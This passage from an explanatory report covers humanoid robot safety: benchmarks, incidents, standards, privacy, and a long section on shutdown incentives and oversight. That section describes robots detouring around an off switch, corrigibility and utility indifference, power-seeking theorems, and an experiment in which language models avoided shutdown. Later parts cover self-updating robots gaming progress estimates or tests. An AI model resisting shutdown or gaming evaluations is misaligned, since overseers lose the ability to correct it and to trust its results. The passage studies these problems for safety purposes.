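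Engineers hold safety equipment to a much stricter standard. ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard, limits safety functions at its second-highest level to one dangerous failure per million hours. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written before ER 2 came out, calls stopping for people "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids safety-critical uses. A robot that works near people therefore needs separate sensors and limits that work even when the AI model is wrong.

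The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests decisions during a task, which is closer to what a working robot has to do. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits, triggering a protective stop after a fault or when someone comes too close, not giving the VLA tasks it probably can't do, and asking a person when an instruction is unclear. DeepMind's launch posts give no scores for the benchmark and refer readers to a separate safety report. All these tests assume well-meaning users, but other researchers study malicious instructions and hacked robots, because models with known vulnerabilities now control machines that can touch people.

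### What incidents, lawsuits and security flaws establish

Accidents can reveal failures in situations that tests didn't cover. A video that spread in July 2025 showed a Unitree humanoid thrashing violently while hanging from a hoist. Its owner, Cix Liv, who runs a robot-fighting company, said the team had run a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If that explanation is right, the policy was generating balancing movements for a robot that wasn't standing on anything. The video is good evidence that a policy can produce violent movements outside its training conditions, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

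SMARTmania reports that NEO nearly fell while closing the dishwasher in a press test, even though a person was controlling it remotely, so human judgement doesn't remove the risk of falling.

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it dismissed him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The complaint gives only one side's account, and a court would have to decide whether its claims are true.

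Security disclosures are easier to check because other experts can repeat the work. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that could give an attacker control of several Unitree robot models, including the G1. Their work shows that the flaw existed in the software they examined, but not that anyone used it to cause harm.

None of these records includes the total hours that robots worked, so they can't provide an accident rate. Even a clean record says little when it is short. If accidents happen at a constant average rate and none occurs in T hours, the true rate could still be as high as:

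upper limit (95% confidence) ≈ 3 / T

Even if Figure's robot injured nobody in its 1,250 hours at BMW, its true injury rate could still be one every 417 hours, or about ten working weeks. BMW had also put up barriers, so the result would be even weaker evidence that the robot is safe in a kitchen.

The same arithmetic applies to proposed safety rules. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, suggest that a robot should be given more autonomy at a site after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt, whose company is developing the scheme, acknowledge that their thresholds have not been empirically validated. Their more useful idea is to approve one robot for one kind of task at one site, since a robot that is safe in a warehouse may not be safe in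 a care home.

### Privacy when a remote operator can see the home

A home robot can also harm people by invading their privacy. NEO's remote operators see through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level. They can connect only with the owner's permission, and lights on the robot's head change colour while they are connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter.

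These protections are incomplete, and some limit what the robot can do. Blurring faces doesn't hide a letter on the table, and a robot that isn't allowed into the bathroom can't clean it. Owners can refuse to let 1X train on their data, but SMARTmania reports that NEO sometimes has to send sensor data to the company's servers even when it works autonomously. 1X says it doesn't store those data.

In 2020, test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum photographed the homes of people who had agreed to supply training data. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures, and some workers shared images, including one of a woman on a toilet, in private social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, and the labelling company both said the sharing broke their agreements. The case shows that consent and a contract may not stop images from spreading once people can see them, though it isn't evidence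 of wrongdoing at 1X. A humanoid's cameras also capture far more of a home than a vacuum cleaner's, which are near the floor.

### Rules for robots that have to balance

Safety standards describe accepted ways to make a product safe. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Existing standards fit humanoids poorly.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in late 2026 | Main gap for humanoids |
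|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised in 2025 | Risks from a robot that moves around |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including in homes | 2014 edition, under revision | No limits or test methods in the proposed update |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft | Homes and public places |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No finished standard for humanoids to support it |

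The safety standard ISO 10218 covers topics such as collisions and emergency stops. According to the website Humanoid Liability, its 2025 revision incorporated an earlier specification that limits how hard a robot may press or strike a person while they work together. But ISO, the international standards organisation, said in its proposal for a humanoid standard that ISO 10218 doesn't address mobility and ISO 13482 doesn't address industry.

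The resulting project, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was a working draft in June 2025 and had reached consultation on a committee draft a year later. Eide and Holt still listed it as a committee draft in September 2026. A full draft for international comment normally comes next. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, describes a three-year schedule from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. On that schedule, the standard would be finished in mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027.

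The finished standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It therefore won't cover Tau's remotely operated cleaners or NEO. Rules for home robots would fit best in ISO 13482, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee has criticized its planned revision. The revision covers hazards, risk assessment and situations of use, but doesn't specify how gentle a robot must be or how a manufacturer should prove it. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China as the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids.

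The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, legally requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, protect its safety software against tampering and keep emergency stops from creating new dangers. The last requirement is hard to meet for a robot that falls when it loses power. An independent body must also check safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This rule applies less clearly to a network that stops learning before sale than to one that keeps learning in use.

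Manufacturers usually show that they comply with such a law by following a European standard that the EU has recognised for the purpose. Work on a European version of the humanoid standard began in January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards body. The European version won't be ready when the law takes effect. Until it is, each company has to make its own case that its robot is safe. 1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027. Even the finished ISO 25785-1 won't settle how a humanoid in a European home should stop without falling on someone.

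## How self-models could affect shutdown, self-preservation and oversight

An emergency stop works only if someone can reach it. A robot that predicts when people will switch it off might start to avoid them, even if its designers never gave it the goal of surviving. But a robot that predicts its own future can also notice that it is about to fail and ask for help.

### A detour around the off switch

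Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a cup and 0 otherwise. The short route to the table passes a person who switches the robot off 20% of the time. A longer route avoids the person but costs 0.05 in lost time. The planner's model predicts that the robot delivers nothing after a shutdown, so:

short route = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

detour = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

The planner's incentive to take the detour comes from combining a prediction about the robot's own future with a score that the robot can earn only while it is running, not from any wish to survive. The planner would go around a wet floor for the same reason if the robot slipped there 20% of the time. If its model left out the person, it would predict success on both routes and choose the short one, with a score of 1.

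A robot can acquire the same habit without an explicit model. If a policy learns by trial and error, and shutdowns end a fifth of its attempts on the short route, the detour earns more reward on average, so training makes the policy more likely to take it.

The G1 that plans its contact with walls and balls already has part of this structure, because its planner assigns zero value to everything after a predicted failure, such as a fall. If its designers had labelled shutdowns as failures in the training data, it would also try to avoid any shutdown it predicted within its next four actions.

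A body model alone does not give a robot the goal of avoiding shutdown. A network that predicts the distance between an arm and a point in space predicts the same distance whether the point is on a cup or on the robot's off switch. To avoid shutdown, a planner also needs a prediction of what people will do and a score that drops when the robot stops. But a good body model would make a robot with that incentive better at avoiding shutdown.

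### Making a shutdown worth as much as a delivery

A simple fix is to give the robot points when someone switches it off, but too many points would give it a reason to provoke people into switching it off. Suppose it can guarantee this by behaving badly, and that doing so also loses it 0.05 points.

| Score for a shutdown | Short route | Detour | Provoking a shutdown | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
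| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.05 | Detour |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Detour |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Short route |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 1.95 | Provoking a shutdown |

When a shutdown also scores 1, the short route is worth 1, so the agent has no reason to take the detour. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved the general version in *Corrigibility*. If the shutdown score is too low, an agent will give up some of its score to prevent the button press, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to cause it. In this example, any shutdown score between 0.75 and about 1.06 gives the agent no reason to do either. The range narrows when manipulation lowers the agent's score by less. If the detour lowers it by only 0.01, the shutdown score must be above 0.95.

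A fixed score for shutdown stops working when the robot's prospects change. Suppose the robot finds that the cup is wet and now expects only a 60% chance of delivering it. A shutdown still scores 1, so the robot expects a higher score if someone switches it off.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested a more flexible approach. He imagined an AI with unknown motives and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong considered making it indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, a correction keeps the two outcomes equal:

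score after a shutdown = basic shutdown score + correction

correction = expected score without a shutdown − expected basic shutdown score

For the wet cup, the correction lowers the score for a shutdown from 1 to 0.6, so the robot gains nothing by causing or preventing one.

This creates new problems, because the robot now plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose it sets up a second robot to carry the tray. If making the second robot obey the same button would lower the first robot's utility by even 0.01, the first robot won't do it.

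It may also arrange for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad outcomes. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the coin, with an expected score of 5, or build a small arm that presses its shutdown button after tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a shutdown is 10. The correction then makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. A robot with the same flaw might do damage after a bad outcome so that someone switches it off.

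Deciding what counts as a shutdown is hard too. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in charge of heavy machinery should stop everything at once, even though that could endanger people nearby. A humanoid that would fall over without power poses a similar problem. Soares and colleagues found no complete solution, and they stress that the shutdown button is a simplified model for studying correction, not a design for real machines.

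A later proposal, *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), argues for giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. But such an AI might manipulate people into switching it off, as in the last row of the table, though the paper treats this problem as less serious than critics do.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defined the shutdown problem in 2024 as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Building on his work, Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in simple grid games that the agents could make longer. The agents learned to choose each possible game length about equally often and to collect as many coins as they could in the time available, so they had no preference for running longer. Thorstad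 (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this can greatly reduce performance. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten, such an agent averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary one gets ten.

### From a chess robot to theorems about power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made the self-preservation argument well known. It describes "drives" as tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless designers counteract them. According to the transcript of a talk he gave that year (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009), he argued that a chess robot will try to keep from being turned off, because it could then play no more chess. He assumed a system that always takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

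Omohundro also predicted that such systems would try to model themselves. A system that can rewrite its own software might change its goals by accident, so it has a reason to understand itself before making changes. Today's robots, by contrast, have self-models because engineers train them to predict their bodies.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the informal argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To illustrate, suppose a robot must end up permanently switched off, still running beside the table, or still running beside the sink. These three states can have scores of 1, 2 and 3 in six different orders. Being off scores highest in two of them, and in the other four an optimal robot avoids being switched off. With nine running states instead of two, being off scores highest in only one tenth of the possible orders.

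The theorems extend this counting argument to more complicated environments. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They measure it by taking the score of the best policy for each of many reward functions and averaging those scores. If the score for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between staying in a state and moving permanently to one other, the first state has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such random scores averages 2/3.

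The theorems make strong assumptions: the environment has finitely many states, the agent fully observes the current one, and its policy is optimal. The result about final states also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. "Most" reward functions means most ways of rearranging a set of rewards among the states, which isn't how engineers choose rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has also argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, which is another reason not to apply the theorems directly to trained robots.

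The theorem doesn't treat shutdown as special. It also implies that an optimal robot tends not to stay forever in any one spot, such as the centre of a room, because there are many other places to go. Thorstad (2026) uses this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to build a counterexample called Dreamland. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can never leave this network once it enters. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can solve the shutdown problem by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, in which case their number is a poor guide to what it will do.

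The objection weakens the theorem as a forecast, but not the example of the cup, where the robot has one known score and avoids the person because of it. Thorstad makes the related point that an agent won't necessarily choose a means just because it is useful. Money would help a person achieve many goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank for it, because they also value other things. Likewise, if the robot lost 0.3 for evading someone who wanted to stop it, the detour would score 0.65 and the robot would no longer take it.

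Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to move the argument from optimal policies to learned goals. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training, and showed that in some new situations most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because training also shapes behaviour in unfamiliar cases. For example, an AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either.

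His best objection is that an attempt to stop a robot gives it information. Suppose the person reaches for the switch because the tea is too hot for the child at the table, so delivering it would score −1 instead of 1:

short route = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

detour = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) − 0.05 = 0.55

A robot that knew this would take the short route. In this example, it would prefer the detour only if it thought a delivery the person wanted to stop would be worth more than 0.25 on average. The solution depends on the robot learning correctly from people. Soares and colleagues warn that a robot may be confident in the wrong answer and still resist correction if its designers made a mistake in how it infers what people want.

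Thorstad accepts that some AI systems sometimes resist shutdown. He describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved maths problems until they saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models, so some of it may have come from confusion about the task. Researchers have also tested shutdown behaviour in robots run by language models, but such tests provide little evidence of how learned body models affect it.

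### Robots that predict their own failures

The arguments about shutdown are mostly theoretical, but experiments support the safety benefits of self-models. Models of body shape already help robots avoid obstacles and detect a stuck joint. A robot that also models its abilities could stop before it drops a cup.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reviews several systems that predict failures. CycleVLA tracks a VLA's progress and consults a vision-language model between subtasks, where failures are more likely. If it predicts a failure, the robot returns to an earlier step and tries again. Sentinel-VLA monitors the whole task with a small network and saves slower reasoning for planning and detected errors. It also finds situations where the robot performs badly and trains on data collected there. Its success rate on real robots was more than 30% higher than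 that of a strong VLA, but because the system both monitors and learns, this result doesn't show how much failure prediction contributed.

SafeFall applies the same idea to balance. A small network monitors the robot for falls, and when it predicts that one is unavoidable, a protective policy takes over to spread the impact and shield vulnerable parts. Nguyen and colleagues report that the developers tested it on a full-size humanoid pulled over by a rope at 3 metres per second.

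Such alarms become harder to use as robots improve. Suppose a robot fails at 10 grips in 100, and its alarm detects 80% of failures but also goes off before 10% of successful grips. Over 100 grips, there will be eight correct alarms and nine false ones. If the robot improves until it fails only once in 100 grips, the same alarm will produce about 12 false alarms for every correct one, and people may start to ignore it.

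A robot can also predict a bad result without treating it as a failure. *GreenWAM* (2026) compares the camera images a WAM predicted with the actual images that followed. In one failed attempt in a familiar scene, the model correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order, but the robot went ahead anyway. A monitor that compared the predicted images with the instruction might have caught the mistake.

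### Plans that people can watch

Predicted video could let people check a robot's plan before it moves. How much they can see depends on how the system uses prediction. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four designs:

| Use of prediction | Example | What a person could watch beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a video, then infer the actions | 1X's model for NEO | A finished five-second video |
| Generate video and actions together | DreamZero | A video of the next 1.6 seconds, still blurred in the fastest version |
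| Use features from partly generated video | Simple-WAM | Frames that are still random noise |
| Predict video only during training | Fast-WAM | Nothing |

Generating NEO's video takes 11 seconds, so a person has time to watch it. DreamZero's network computes each chunk in 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve every one, so software would have to do most of the checking.

Engineers also have good reasons to choose designs that generate less video for people to inspect. *mimic-video* (2025) reports that its policy performed best when it used video that was only partly generated, probably because finishing the video added errors. *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026) skips video generation on the robot to save time and avoid errors. Instead, it trains an image encoder to reproduce a video generator's useful features from the current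 view alone.

A decoder can turn a latent plan into a picture, as in ω-0, but it may leave out something that affects the robot's choice.

Even a perfect video shows what a robot will do without showing why. In the example of the cup, it would show the robot walking around a person, which looks polite. Someone who could read the planner's scores would see that the short route lost 0.2 because of a predicted shutdown. This problem would be easier to detect in a planner with clearly labelled predictions than in one that produces realistic video.

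### Whether the video determines the movement

People can rely on a predicted video only if the robot does what the video shows. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) calls a system that converts video into actions "faithful" if those actions reliably produce the predicted change in the image. It finds that standard inverse dynamics models can become less faithful when they have little training data or must control more degrees of freedom. This is a concern for humanoids, which have many joints and relatively few recordings to train on.

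Training one network on both video and actions may help. Ye and colleagues observed that DreamZero's actions closely matched its generated video in examples of new tasks. But *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) found that WAMs can predict plausible video and still produce unreliable actions. It attributes this partly to features that mix movement with appearance. It trains the video network to match a separate image encoder that represents objects and their positions more clearly.

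*GreenWAM* gives a numerical comparison. In successful attempts in familiar scenes, its predicted images were better than a simple repetition of the last camera image by a median of 9.6 decibels. The measure, PSNR, is logarithmic:

reduction in squared error = 10^(9.6/10) ≈ 9

The predictions' squared error was about one ninth as large. But in a failed attempt in a randomised scene, the predicted video differed from what the robot did. Predicted video may therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where people most need to check it.

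A video can match a robot's movement without having caused it, since both could come from the same internal features. Researchers can test this by changing the video and checking whether the actions change. In the noise test by Tang and colleagues, the actions barely changed. So someone who approved a video because a cup looked secure might be judging details that had little effect on the robot's actions.

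If the video reliably shows what will happen, a person can veto the plan before the robot carries it out. Correcting the plan by editing the video also requires the robot's actions to depend on the edited part. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) proposes scoring how well a WAM's predicted future fits its actions, then using the score to choose among eight candidates. This could filter out inconsistent plans, but choosing the highest-scoring plan may also select for errors that the score can't detect.

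### Robots that keep learning after deployment

Even a careful safety test may no longer apply if the robot changes afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues describe humanoids that update themselves from experience. They divide such a robot into five parts: its policy, its perception, its memory (including its world model), its way of planning tasks, and its model of its body. The basic update is:

next version of the robot = E(current version, new experience, update settings)

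E is the procedure that makes the changes. The robot acts with a fixed version for hours to months, then replaces it. A slower process can also change the update settings, so the robot may alter how it learns as well as what it knows. Nguyen and colleagues want E to improve performance over the robot's whole life, with penalties for forgetting skills and for changing faster than anyone can check.

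Learning during use can help with unfamiliar tasks. EVOLVE-VLA uses a separate network to estimate its progress during a task and learns from these estimates. It succeeded in 20.8% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, while ordinary training on demonstrations gave no successes. But a robot that learns from estimates of its own progress may learn to raise the estimates without completing the task.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose five layers of protection:

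- *Small steps.* A limit on the size of each update makes a bad change easier to detect and reverse.
- *World-model check.* The updated robot first acts in a simulator or learned world model.
- *No loss of safety skills.* An update must not make the robot worse at a protected list of skills.
- *Agreement with people's aims.* Any goals or rewards that the robot creates must still match what its users and operators want.
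- *Human control.* People can pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts.

One of the two gaps they identify is that no humanoid system they know of enforces the protection of safety skills. An average success rate can hide the loss of such a skill. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 situations require the robot to stop for a person. An update raises its success in the other 990 from 90% to 92%, but cuts its success at stopping from 100% to 50%. Overall success still rises from 90.1% to 91.6%.

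The other gap is that most safeguards ignore changes in the body model, so the world-model check tests updates against an outdated model of the body. Suppose a worn arm moves only 0.8 cm per unit of command, but the check still uses the factory value of 1 cm. To move the arm 10 cm, an update correctly raises the command from 10 to 12.5, but the check rejects it because it predicts a 2.5 cm overshoot. If the check is later updated to 0.8 cm and not changed back after a technician repairs the arm, it approves the same command, which now overshoots by 2.5 cm, perhaps into someone's hand.

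Replacing a gripper causes the same difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing only small updates until the robot has used the new gripper enough to predict its behaviour. This works only if the robot can accurately estimate its own uncertainty.

Obeying the stop button should be one of the protected skills. Soares and colleagues showed that an agent with their indifference correction would give up its shutdown behaviour to avoid even a slight inconvenience when rewriting its own code. The update procedure therefore has to enforce that behaviour from outside the agent.

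A robot that updates itself is also harder to test. If it can choose its own tasks and predict which ones it will fail, it may avoid those tasks and get a misleadingly high score on a fixed test. Nguyen and colleagues propose tracking how fast the robot adapts, how much it forgets, how much performance it loses during a change, and how often its safety skills get worse. They found no benchmark designed to track these in humanoids.
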